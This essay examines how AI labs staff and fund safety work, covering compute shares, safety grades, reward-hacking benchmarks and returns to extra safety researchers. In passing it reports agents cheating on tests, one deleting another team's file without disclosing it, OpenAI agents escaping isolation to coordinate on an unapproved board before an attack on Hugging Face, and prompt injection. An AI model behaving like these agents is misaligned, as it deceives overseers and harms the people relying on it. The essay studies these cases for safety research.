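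A single week's figure gives a rough idea of safety's share, so it would be surprising if Anthropic's usual figure, on the same definition, were 40%. But one week can't show a trend, and it may not be typical, because research compute can change sharply when large training runs start or end. Suppose safety work uses 6 units every week and all other research uses 94. If a large training run ends and frees 40 of those 94 units for customers, safety's share rises from 6% to 10%. If a new run instead adds 50 units to the original 94, the share falls to 4%. A year of weekly figures would average out these swings, and IT之家 reports that Anthropic hopes to keep publishing such data.

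Anthropic also gave a figure of about 12%, which news outlets explain in two ways. IT之家 describes it as safety's share of the compute used for AI-driven research, meaning research that AI systems largely carry out themselves. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* describes it as AI-driven research's share of all research compute, whether or not the subject is safety.

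On IT之家's reading, safety's share of compute is twice as high in AI-driven research (12%) as in research overall (6%). AI-driven research could then use at most half of research compute, since 12% of half is already the full 6%. On EconoTimes' reading, the 12% figure contains no information about safety.

One reason to favor EconoTimes is that it also reports Anthropic discussed limiting the share of compute available to AI research agents, and anyone setting such a limit would want to know the current share. But IT之家's account is more detailed and appeared within a day of the disclosure. Because the two accounts conflict, the 12% figure shouldn't be used as evidence in an argument about safety. Both outlets agree on the 6% figure.

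### Comparing 6% with 20%

If OpenAI's compute had tripled every year, even the generous reading of its pledge would have required only about 0.7% of its total compute by July 2026. Anthropic's 6% is a share of research compute alone, so it has to be scaled down for comparison. If research took half of Anthropic's compute, the 6% would be 3% of the total, about four times what the pledge required of OpenAI. The two shares would be roughly equal only if research took as little as an eighth of Anthropic's compute.

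The comparison is also rough because OpenAI's pledge was for work on superintelligence, while Anthropic's figure covers safety research in general. It also compares what OpenAI promised with an estimate of what Anthropic actually uses. OpenAI may give safety far more compute than its pledge requires.

A small share can also be a large amount. You put Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or close to $40 billion a year, compared with $433 million in 2023. If only a fifth of that $40 billion went to research, 6% of the research spending would give Anthropic's safety researchers a compute budget of about $480 million a year, more than the whole company had in 2023.

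That growth might reassure someone who judges safety by an absolute standard, but anyone who wants safety to keep pace with capabilities would look at the other 94%.

### Why compute share differs from effort

IT之家 also reports Anthropic's argument that safety research usually needs much less compute than training a frontier model, so safety's share of compute doesn't directly measure the company's overall effort on safety. A company with a low share has an obvious interest in saying this, but it is correct. A researcher working out how someone might misuse a model, or reading transcripts of its behavior, may use almost no compute for weeks, while a single large training run can occupy thousands of chips in that time.

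In the invented lab from earlier, the 80 safety researchers are 14% of safety researchers and capabilities staff combined, but safety gets 3% of research compute. Even if those 80 people use all of safety's compute, each of the 500 capabilities staff uses about five times as much on average. Using the 3% to estimate the share of people's time spent on safety would therefore give a figure almost five times too low.

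Safety's share of compute can also fall because safety work becomes more efficient. Suppose a safety team uses 6% of research compute to test new models for deception, then finds a method that gives equally good results with half the compute. If capabilities staff take over the spare chips, safety's share falls to 3%, though the lab does as much testing as before. A wasteful method would raise the share without adding any testing. A lab under pressure to report a high share would therefore have little reason to look for a more efficient test.

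A low share could mean that safety researchers don't need more compute, or that they need it and can't get it. Kahn's report of refused requests is therefore more informative about the marginal return to compute than the New Yorker's figure of 1% to 2%, because a refusal means that a researcher had an experiment in mind and could not run it. The report isn't conclusive, since capabilities staff also ask for more than they get, and some of the refused experiments may have been poor ones. It would be most useful to compare refusal rates for safety and capabilities proposals of similar quality, but no lab appears to have published these.

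The gap between safety's share of compute and its share of research effort may narrow as AI takes over more of the research, because work such as reading transcripts uses compute when AI agents do it but is paid for in salaries when people do it. Anthropic estimated that its Claude models led about 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a report on how AI is changing work inside the company, points out that an automated AI researcher can also be an automated safety researcher. If agents come to do most of both safety and capabilities work, the division of compute between the two will be close to the division of labor, and headcount will be a less useful measure of safety's share of the work.

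### What other labs have disclosed

That report, which OpenAI published on September 6, 2026, is the closest counterpart from another lab, but it mostly measures speed. OpenAI found that its researchers were using coding agents throughout the day, contributing code faster and running more experiments. It also announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The report's headings cover daily work, experiments, the uses of agents and the pacing of model development, but not the division of compute between safety and capabilities.

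*OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reported that, in the same few days, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules. To know whether OpenAI was shifting its own resources in that direction, readers would need the same kind of figure from OpenAI that Anthropic gave.

OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report, from November 18, has sections on agent use, lines of code, experiments and where researchers spend their time. None of its headings mentions safety's share of compute either. The section on researchers' time is the most relevant to staffing. Sorting those hours into safety and capabilities would give OpenAI a measure of effort that includes people who do some of each, which neither a headcount nor a compute share can provide.

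Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI do not appear to have published what share of their compute goes to safety. Outsiders can sometimes estimate a lab's total compute because data centers and chip purchases are hard to hide. Epoch AI, for instance, estimated that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's operational AI compute for research, training and serving customers at the end of 2025. But the purpose of each computing job is visible only in the lab's own records.

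## Whether labs with more safety staff get better safety results

The most direct argument for a larger safety staff would be that labs with more safety staff produce safer models. Two public comparisons from 2026 are relevant: an expert panel's grades for nine companies, and a set of tests that measure how often AI agents cheat. xAI, which has the fewest known safety staff of the large American labs, does badly in both. Otherwise, neither comparison shows a clear link between staffing and results.

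### An expert panel's grades

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute published overall scores on a scale where an A is worth 4.0 and a C is worth 2.0. Each score is an average over six domains, of which Current Harms comes closest to measuring results.

| Company | Overall score | Current Harms grade |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | B- |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C |
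| Meta | 1.32 | D- |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | C- |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | C- |
| xAI | 0.65 | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | D- |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F |

Seven outside experts graded the companies. The institute gave them evidence on 37 indicators, drawn from public documents and the companies' survey answers. Each expert graded the domains that matched their expertise and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute then averaged the experts' grades in each domain.

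xAI is far below the other three labs Olson covered, both in its grade and in her count of safety staff. But Anthropic scored higher than OpenAI, even though OpenAI had more safety staff by her count than Anthropic and Google DeepMind combined.

Even the xAI result is partly circular, because the experts considered staffing when they graded. They faulted xAI for having no meaningful safety team, and the first recommendation to the company was to build a substantial one. In the Safety Frameworks domain, they raised the grades of Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud slightly because both have dedicated safety teams. The grades therefore can't independently show that safety staff improve safety, since the experts assumed this when grading.

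Z.ai's safety team probably had little direct effect on its overall score. Neither Z.ai nor DeepSeek has published a safety framework, and in that domain Z.ai received a D- and DeepSeek an F. Even if Z.ai's safety team accounted for the whole difference between those grades, it would have added only about 0.1 to the overall score. The effect on xAI's score is harder to estimate because the individual grades are confidential and the experts chose their own weights.

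Staff size can also affect a lab's grade indirectly. Most of the indicators concern what a company has written down, such as its safety framework, its whistleblowing policy and its reports on dangerous-capability tests, and one is whether the company answered the institute's own survey. A lab with more safety and policy staff can produce more of these documents and so earn a higher grade, even if its models are no safer. The institute acknowledges that poor transparency is difficult to distinguish from poor practice.

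The Current Harms domain avoids some of this because it includes scores on safety benchmarks and a record of serious incidents. xAI failed here too, after reports that its Grok model had produced sexual images of people, including minors, on a large scale. This is evidence of bad results at a lab with almost no safety staff, but the link between staffing and results is weaker elsewhere in the domain. Z.ai, which put its safety staff at "10+", got a better grade than Meta, a far larger company that hasn't published a number.

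Changes in rank over time could be more informative than a single ranking, but they can also reflect changes in the grading. xAI fell from fourth place to seventh between December 2025 and July 2026. In that period, the institute added indicators for major incidents and military use, and a new expert joined the panel. xAI also had not returned the survey.

### How often AI agents cheat

Gray Swan, an AI security company, launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own safety tests, on December 1, 2026. It includes a test of reward hacking, which means getting credit for a task by cheating. The company ran 20 models through 25 scenarios and averaged the share of runs in which each model cheated.

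*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) lists three kinds of behavior that counted as cheating: tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. In one scenario, Gray Swan asked an agent to free up space in shared file storage. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion.

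| Model | Company | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

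The link between safety staff and cheating rates in this table depends on which Google model is used. When only each company's best model is counted, OpenAI has the most safety staff and the lowest rate, and xAI has the fewest and the highest rate. Gemini 4 Neon cheated far less often than Grok 4.7, but Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated more often, even though Google DeepMind has many more safety staff than xAI.

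The rates for the two Google models differ almost eightfold. The size of Google DeepMind's safety staff can't explain this on its own, because the same company made both. Flash is Google's name for its faster, cheaper models, and Gemini 3.8 belongs to an earlier generation than Gemini 4, so differences in model size and training methods may account for much of the gap. Even within one generation, Gemini 4 Hydrogen cheated more than twice as often as Gemini 4 Neon, and Gray Swan's dates for the two models are six days apart.

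Staffing could still matter if Google's safety staff spent most of their time on the flagship model and little on Flash. The relevant figure would then be the hours of safety work on each model, which no lab publishes.

The test can distinguish the best models from the worst, but not models with similar rates. Faisal reports that the confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. Gray Swan ran each variant of a scenario five times, but repeating a scenario adds less information than testing a new one. The rates for OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models are close enough that a different set of scenarios might reverse their order.

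Other tests produce different rankings, so anyone claiming that more staff brings better results has to specify which results. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads, such as a web page. Two Google models, Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon, resisted this best, with attackers succeeding 2.3% and 2.5% of the time, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report.

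Gray Swan also has ties to the companies it tests. Its cofounder and chief scientist, Zico Kolter, chairs the safety committee of OpenAI's board, and Gray Swan sells private evaluations to AI developers. It says it pays for the public tests itself under a written conflict-of-interest policy. Google's lead on prompt injection is weak evidence that the tests don't simply favor OpenAI. But outsiders can't rerun the tests, because Gray Swan keeps the test items private so that labs can't train on them.

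### How instructions change the rate

Different instructions can sharply change a model's cheating rate, even when the model and the lab's staff stay the same. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions. The models cheated in 33.0% of cases under the ordinary instructions and in 8.5% under the strictest, which listed forbidden behaviors and warned that cheating meant failure. Four models cheated more often when told not to, so the wording can affect how models rank against each other as well as their average cheating rate.

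In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) had an earlier version of OpenAI's Astra play chess, with a prompt saying the games were a test of "your ability". Astra used a chess engine in all 20 games. When Hoang specified that "your own ability" meant the model's own reasoning, it used the engine in none of five games. Astra may have been cheating in the first 20 games, or it may have reasonably interpreted a vague instruction.

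The UK's AI Security Institute defines cheating more narrowly than Gray Swan does. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* defines it as going outside the scope of the task or doing something the rules explicitly prohibit. The institute looked for cheating with an automated monitor and warned that its rates are lower bounds, since the monitor can miss cases. Every frontier model it tested tried to cheat on cybersecurity evaluations by this definition, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*.

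### Why comparing labs can't settle the question

There are very few frontier labs. Even if staffing had no effect, a ranking of four labs by safety staff would exactly match their ranking by safety results one time in 24 by chance. Testing more models per lab gives a better measure of each lab's results but doesn't increase the number of labs. Many published comparisons are also too small to measure the results well. *Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models* (2025) found a 34-point gap between the best and worst average scores, but with only ten evaluations per model, no model differed from the others by a statistically significant margin.

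The staffing figures are worse than the results, since Olson's count is too rough to rank even four labs with confidence.

The labs differ in many other ways that affect results. A richer lab can afford both more safety staff and better training data. A stronger model may cheat less because it can solve the task honestly. But The Decoder reports a warning from the UK institute that more capable models could find ways to cheat that are harder to detect, in which case part of any fall in the measured rate would come from cheating that testers missed.

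A lab's leadership could also affect both its staffing and its safety results. A chief executive who distrusts separate safety departments, as Musk does, is likely to hire few safety staff and may be quicker to release a model with weak safeguards. xAI's poor results would then come partly from its leaders' decisions, and hiring 50 safety researchers who had no say in those decisions might change little.

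Incidents can also cause labs to hire more safety staff. During the July 2026 escape that ended in the attack on Hugging Face, about 1,200 OpenAI agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board, according to Faisal. The company had meant to keep those agents isolated. If OpenAI hired more safety staff in response, a comparison at the end of the year would show a lab with a large safety staff and a serious incident, and the staff would look ineffective or even harmful.

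Safety staff also find problems that would otherwise go unrecorded. Suppose the invented lab's 80 safety researchers find 400 of the 1,000 flaws in its model, while a rival's 20 find 100 of the 1,000 in its own. The two models are equally flawed, but the better-staffed lab's record looks four times worse.

The harms that worry people most are too rare to compare between labs. Suppose a well-staffed lab would cause a serious accident once in 20 years on average, and a poorly staffed one once in ten. After five years, there is a 47% chance that neither has had an accident. If at least one has, there is a one-in-three chance that the well-staffed lab had the first accident.

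Near misses are more common but hard to turn into rates. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a list from a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, includes 25 cases in which an agent both overstepped its instructions and deceived someone. No agent in the listed incidents took effective steps to disable monitoring or erase the evidence. Because 18 of the incidents come from METR's own evaluations, the number for each lab would depend partly on which models METR tested.

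A much larger collection, Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, has 3,607 user reports. An AI classifier rated 121 of them as severe. The reports are unverified, and the collection doesn't include the number of tasks that agents completed without trouble, so an agent could have the most reports because it has the most users.

### What a better study would need

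A more informative study would follow one lab across many releases. The company's leadership and its definition of safety work change less from one release to the next than they differ between companies. For each release, the researchers would need:

- the hours of safety work on that model, by type of work, including hours from people outside the safety teams
- the compute that went to safety work on it
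- a measure of the model's general ability
- its defect rate on a fixed set of tests that outsiders run
- defects found after release, per million tasks, with a note of who found them

They could then estimate an equation such as

log *d* = *a* + *b* log *h* + *c* log *q* + *k m*

where *d* is the defect rate, *h* is hours of safety work, *q* is safety compute and *m* is the model's ability. The number of most interest is *b*. If it were −0.3, doubling the hours while holding compute and ability fixed would go with a 19% lower defect rate.

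The defect rate has to be measured the same way each time. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) offers one way to do this for cheating. It plants shortcuts in coding tasks so that a program can detect when an agent takes one, without relying on human or AI judges, who both make mistakes. A lab could still train its models to avoid those shortcuts, so the outside testers would need to keep some of them secret.

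The testers would also need about 1,100 independent runs on each model to have an 80% chance of telling a 4% defect rate from a 2% rate at the usual 5% significance level.

Outsiders have begun to collect data on safety results. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, which introduces a monitoring platform from the Chinese organization Concordia AI, argues for repeated measurement because developers' own assessments aren't standardized and one-off outside tests don't track change. The platform covers 15 developers, and Gray Swan already has reports on 78 models. Only the labs have the matching data on staffing. Anthropic's compute estimate and OpenAI's figures on where researchers spend their time suggest that labs could assemble at least some of it fairly easily.

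Even with complete records, a lab would probably assign more safety staff to the models it worried about most, so safety work would appear to cause defects. A lab with 40 minor releases a year could avoid this problem by choosing 20 at random to receive two extra safety engineers for two weeks, while all 40 kept their normal review. Any difference in defects between the groups, beyond chance, would then be due to the extra staff.

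Such an experiment would measure how extra work on safeguards and testing affects ordinary defects. It would reveal much less about alignment research, which may take years to affect a model and then affects every release at once.

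## Whether each added safety researcher achieves less or more than the last

No lab appears to have published an experiment measuring how much each added safety researcher achieves, so arguments about this rely on how research teams work in general and on studies of other sciences. A very small safety team may well gain more from each hire than from the one before, while a large team probably gains less. How much less depends on whether the new hires get compute and, increasingly, on what AI agents can do without them.

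### Why returns might diminish

A sensible manager starts with the most promising projects. If the invented lab ranks 100 projects and puts one of its 80 researchers on each of the top 80, the next 20 hires get the 20 least promising and should achieve less. How much less depends on how accurate the ranking is. If the list were in random order, the 90th project would be worth as much on average as the 10th. Managers can rank routine work, such as fixing known weaknesses in a classifier, better than open-ended research, so the argument applies more to routine work.

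Researchers also repeat each other's work. Suppose a model has 1,000 flaws and each researcher independently finds five of them at random. The first 80 researchers find about 330 different flaws, or 4.1 each. The next 80 add 2.8 each, and the 160 after that add 1.5 each, because earlier researchers have already found most of the same flaws. A manager can reduce the overlap by giving people different parts of the model to examine. Separate labs can't easily do this, since each keeps much of its work private.

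A shortage of supervisors is a third constraint. New researchers need someone to suggest problems and catch their mistakes, and a young field has few people who can do that. If McAleese's estimates of the field's size are right, at least 700 of the 1,100 people working on AI safety in 2025 had joined since 2022. A lab can hire graduates faster than it can train them to supervise. Fred Brooks, who managed the development of a large IBM operating system, wrote in 1975 that adding people to a late software project makes it later, because experienced staff stop work to train them and everyone has more colleagues to keep informed. Doubling a team from 10 people to 20 raises the number of pairs who might need to talk from 45 to 190.

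Some research also has to happen in order. If three experiments take a month each and each depends on the result of the one before, no number of people can finish all three in under three months. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* treats this as a ceiling on useful research effort, set by the means to divide, coordinate and integrate the work. In its account, each extra person adds a full share until the raw inputs, such as people and compute, reach that ceiling. Further people then add nothing until the lab finds a better way to organize the work, such as tools that coordinate teams of AI agents.

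### The logarithmic rule

A common rule of thumb for diminishing returns is logarithmic:

*S*(*n*) = *k* log₂ *n*

where *S* is the safety that *n* people produce and *k* is the amount that each doubling adds. Going from 200 to 400 people therefore adds as much as going from 100 to 200, though it takes twice as many hires. The marginal return is proportional to 1/*n*, so the 400th person adds about half as much as the 200th.

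| Staff | Added safety |
|---|---|
| 100 to 200 | 1.00 *k* |
| 200 to 300 | 0.58 *k* |
| 300 to 400 | 0.42 *k* |

One argument for the rule comes from essays that Owen Cotton-Barratt, a mathematician then at Oxford, wrote in 2014 about problems of unknown difficulty. If a problem might take anywhere from 10 to 10,000 person-years to solve, and there is no evidence about which order of magnitude is right, then each of the roughly ten doublings in that range is equally likely to include the true difficulty. Raising the effort from 100 to 200 person-years, or from 200 to 400, therefore adds about ten percentage points to the chance of success.

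The argument holds only if researchers don't know how much work a problem needs. If they had good reason to think it needed about 300 person-years, the 100 person-years from 250 to 350 would be worth far more than the first 100. The rule also can't hold at the extremes. It has no upper limit, although a model has only so many flaws to find. For very small teams it gives implausible results, such as a fourth researcher adding almost sixty times as much as a 201st.

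It also matters whose staff *n* counts. If labs publish their alignment research, a new hire at one lab joins a field-wide effort, so the lab's own headcount is a poor guide to the marginal return. Safeguards are different because each lab has to build and run its own. Someone who builds monitors at xAI doesn't become less useful because OpenAI already has many people doing the same job.

### Why returns might increase

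Some safety work is of little use until a team reaches a minimum size. Keeping one person on duty at all times takes 168 hours a week, or 4.2 people working forty hours each, and about five after allowing for holidays and illness. With four people, some hours have no cover, and an attacker who learns the schedule can attack during them. The fifth hire may therefore add more protection than the fourth.

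Shared tools also favor larger teams. Suppose ten engineers build a testing system that saves every other safety researcher a fifth of their time. With 20 other researchers, this frees the equivalent of four people, so the lab would have done better to put the engineers on research directly. With 80, it frees the equivalent of 16, so building the system was the better use of the ten engineers.

The case for increasing returns is clearest where a protection works only if every part is present. Suppose a lab must do five things to prevent a particular disaster:

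- test for the dangerous capability
- build a classifier that blocks it
- monitor the model in use
- respond to alerts
- keep thieves from copying the model

If a protection depends on five tasks that each need ten people, a lab with 40 people could fully staff only four of them, and the protection would fail. The lab could instead assign eight people to each task. If each task then had an 80% chance of working, and the tasks succeeded or failed independently, the chance that all five would work is 0.8⁵, or 33%.

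| Safety staff, spread evenly | Chance that all five tasks work | Gain from the last five people |
|---|---|---|
| 35 | 17% | 9 points |
| 40 | 33% | 16 points |
| 45 | 59% | 26 points |
| 50 | 100% | 41 points |

Each group of five researchers adds more than the one before, until the 51st researcher, who adds nothing to these tasks. A lab that judged its next hires by what the previous ones achieved would stop hiring too early.

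The five tasks in the example are like links in a chain, but real protections are often less fragile because many of them work as layers. If each layer independently stops 90% of attacks, the first stops 90% of the total, the second another 9% and the third 0.9%, so returns diminish steeply. Much of the disagreement about marginal hires could come from whether people picture a chain or layers. Most labs have some of each. A classifier and a monitor back each other up, but neither helps after someone has stolen the model and removed them.

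The two cases are compatible if each added researcher achieves more than the last until the team reaches some minimum size, and less after that. A minimum of 50 people, for example, would be 10% of a technical staff of 500 but 1% of a technical staff of 5,000, so a small lab could need a much larger share than a big one to get the same protection.

### Evidence from hiring and from other sciences

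Economists who study research usually account for duplicated work by assuming that *n* researchers produce output in proportion to *n* raised to a power, λ, between 0 and 1. If λ is 1, no work is duplicated, and doubling the researchers doubles the output. If λ is 0.75, doubling them raises output by 68%, and if λ is 0.5, by 41%. Economists find λ hard to measure because the number of researchers grows over the same decades in which the remaining problems get harder, and both effects lower output per person.

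The best-known measurement of research productivity is in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb, 2020), which compared the rate of progress in several fields with the number of researchers working in them. Chip density kept doubling at the same rate, but this took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. That is strong evidence that output per researcher can fall a long way in a field that is still advancing quickly. The added researchers may still have been worth hiring, because without them the doublings would have slowed. AI safety is much younger than chip design and may still have many easy problems left.

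Studies of team size are more about how people work together than how many researchers a field should have. In 2019 Lingfei Wu, Dashun Wang and James Evans analyzed more than 65 million papers, patents and software products. They called a work disruptive if later work cited it without also citing its sources, and found that smaller teams tended to produce disruptive work while larger teams tended to develop existing ideas. This suggests that a lab with 100 new alignment researchers might do better with twenty small groups than with one large project. But small teams may choose different kinds of problems, so splitting a large team wouldn't necessarily make its work more original.

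A natural experiment comes closer to measuring what one person adds. In a 2010 paper, Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Jialan Wang studied 112 eminent life scientists who died unexpectedly while still active. Their collaborators' quality-adjusted output fell by 5% to 8% and stayed lower. If a senior researcher has 20 such collaborators, a 5% loss for each adds up to one collaborator's entire output, on top of the senior researcher's own. An experienced hire can therefore be worth much more than a count of their papers suggests, which supports the idea that supervisors are the scarce input. The study covered eminent scientists, though, and an average hire's effect is likely to be much smaller.

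Surveys of employers provide more direct evidence. In 2018, 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, surveyed leaders of organizations in the effective altruism movement, including some that work on AI safety. It asked how much money would make up for losing a typical recent hire for three years. For senior hires, the average answer was in the millions of dollars, far more than three years' salary.

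These answers suggest that good people were harder to find than money. They are weak evidence about the value of the next hire, because they describe people already chosen over other applicants, and the applicants who were turned down may be worth much less. The figures also include the trouble of recruiting and training a replacement. They come from small nonprofits in 2018, when no frontier lab had 200 safety staff.

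### How staff and compute combine

An added researcher who can't run experiments may achieve little, however many good ideas are left. A formula by Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, gives a rough way to calculate this. It comes from an appendix to Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, an essay on how much AI was speeding up work at Anthropic:

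progress = labor^0.55 × compute^0.45

Here progress means the rate of improvement in AI methods, and compute means computing power for experiments.

| Change | Progress |
|---|---|
| Double the labor only | 1.46 times |
| Double the compute only | 1.37 times |
| Double both | 2 times |

Greenblatt's labor term is the speed at which existing employees work, so the 1.46 is the effect of doubling that speed. People sometimes use it as the effect of doubling a lab's staff, but that overstates the gain from hiring. Greenblatt says that multiplying the number of people is "much less useful" than multiplying their speed, partly because people have to coordinate and some work has to be done in sequence. If doubling headcount helps only as much as making everyone 41% faster, as with a λ of 0.5, progress rises by 21%, and doubling both headcount and compute multiplies progress by 1.65 instead of 2.

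The exponents are uncertain too. Greenblatt considers 0.7 for labor and 0.3 for compute somewhat plausible, as well as 0.3 for labor and 0.7 for compute. Doubling the speed of labor would then multiply progress by between 1.23 and 1.62. He leaves out the tendency for later discoveries to be harder than earlier ones.

Greenblatt designed the formula for research that makes AI more capable, so applying it to safety research is an assumption. The assumption is probably reasonable for work that involves training many models, such as testing a new alignment method. For work that needs hardly any compute, such as planning how someone might misuse a model, the exponent on labor should be close to 1. A lab could estimate each team's exponent on compute by asking how much more slowly the team would work with a tenth of its compute. If the answer is 2.5 times, the exponent is about 0.4, since 10^0.4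 is about 2.5.

The formula also assumes a particular degree of substitution between people and compute. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses a more general version with an extra parameter, σ, for how easily one can replace the other. At σ = 1 it reduces to Greenblatt's form. Above 1, people and compute are substitutes, and below 1 each is of limited use without the other. With weights of 0.55 on labor and 0.45 on compute, and no change in compute, the results are:

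| σ | Labor doubled | Labor multiplied by ten |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.38 times | 1.98 times |
| 1 | 1.46 times | 3.55 times |
| 2 | 1.51 times | 4.79 times |

The elasticity of substitution between labor and compute (σ) has little effect on how much output rises when labor doubles, but a large effect when labor increases tenfold. At σ = 0.5, even unlimited labor alone could not raise output above 2.2 times its starting level. The paper's estimates, from data on four leading AI companies, conflict. One model implies that labor and compute are good substitutes, while another, which accounts for the growing size of frontier experiments, implies the opposite. Someone who wants to double a lab's safety staff therefore doesn't need to know which estimate is right, but someone who wants ten times as many safety staff does, unless they also ask for more compute.

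OpenAI refused compute requests from its Superalignment team. A team that already has more experiments than it can run will gain little from another researcher who proposes more. At such a lab, the return from adding staff alone could look low even though adding both staff and compute would be worthwhile.

### How much AI already speeds up research

All of this assumes that people do the research. Anthropic says Claude led 26% of its AI R&D work in August 2026, a figure that Campbell (2026) also reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. This figure measures who leads the work, not how much faster it goes. If Claude's 26% took no human time and everything else stayed the same, the staff could cover 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as much work. The real effect could be larger, since Claude also helps with work that people lead, or smaller, since people have to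 check what it does. Greenblatt similarly argues that AI doing 90% of the work is far less useful than employees who are ten times faster.

Estimates of how much AI speeds up staff vary widely. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 employees on its research teams, and the median respondent thought they produced about four times as much with its Mythos Preview model as they would have without AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which reports the poll, says the true figure was probably somewhat lower. Greenblatt guessed that AI was as useful as making everyone 1.55 times faster. By his formula, that would speed up progress in AI methods by 27%, compared with 115% if the employees' figure were correct.

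There are good reasons to discount the poll. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic survey about AI's effect on research and objected to its small sample, framing and coarse answer options. METR also cited its own research on how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a better method, though only as a pilot. METR gave all participants the same task, making a program that trains a model run faster, and randomly assigned them to use either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. People using Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what Opus 4.6 users achieved in eight, making them 1.8 times as fast. Random assignment keeps better researchers from skewing the results by choosing better tools. But the task was scored automatically, as much capabilities work is, and the comparison was with another strong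 model rather than with no AI.

METR's main evidence about overall progress comes from the eleven weeks its staff spent at Anthropic between August and October 2026. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that perhaps 80% of the acceleration was due to AI. Bot Mutiny's news summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), gives METR's range for the speed-up as 1.3 to 3 times. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to a statement in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

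METR saw no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would stop capabilities research from accelerating further, a conclusion Mowshowitz (2026) highlights in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. If that is right, the limit on useful effort that Epoch AI describes was not yet slowing capabilities research at Anthropic. Safety research may be different. METR had also planned to check how Anthropic divided its compute between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped that part midway, according to Bot Mutiny. So METR's assessment doesn't show whether safety research sped up as much as capabilities research did.

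Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a lab whose researchers become faster has a strong incentive to give them proportionally more compute, because they have more ideas to test. He quotes a researcher at Anthropic who is "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute, no longer bottlenecked on code". Under Greenblatt's formula, the extra compute would account for 45% of the resulting progress, and AI's share of the acceleration would fall from METR's 80% to 44%. This calculation assumes that compute doesn't get more expensive as a lab uses more of it, which Tadepalli admits is probably false. If it does get more expensive, AI's share would be higher.

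Suppose AI tools make all of a lab's researchers twice as fast, and the lab doubles the compute for capabilities research but not for safety research. By the formula, capabilities research then goes twice as fast, but safety research goes only 1.46 times as fast. Safety research falls behind even though its share of headcount hasn't changed.

Hiring alone would be an expensive way to close the gap. To double safety research without more compute, a lab would have to make its safety staff 3.5 times faster. A July 2026 note by METR gives about the same figure for research and development at Anthropic as a whole. To get the same result by hiring, a lab would need at least 3.5 times as many people, or about twelve times as many if λ is 0.5.

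### AI agents that do alignment research

In April 2026 Anthropic published an experiment in which Claude agents researched whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. People may one day face the same problem in supervising AI more capable than they are. The score measured how much of the gap was closed between the weak model's performance alone and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents, which proposed hypotheses, tested them and shared findings, closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of compute.

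If the two people worked forty hours each, they made more progress per hour than the agents did. But agent hours are cheap, and many agents can work at once. At the invented lab's cost of $500,000 per person per year, two people cost about $20,000 for a week, so the agents closed four times as much of the gap for slightly less money. The comparison is a little unfair to the people, who might have closed more of the gap with more time.

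Anthropic lists two larger caveats. The agents' result didn't transfer cleanly to models of the size it sells, and people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. Both limit what the experiment implies for staffing. Alignment research is difficult in large part because nobody has a reliable way to score whether a model will behave well in untested situations. Agents can search very efficiently for methods that score well, but someone has to judge whether a high score predicts good behavior outside the experiment.

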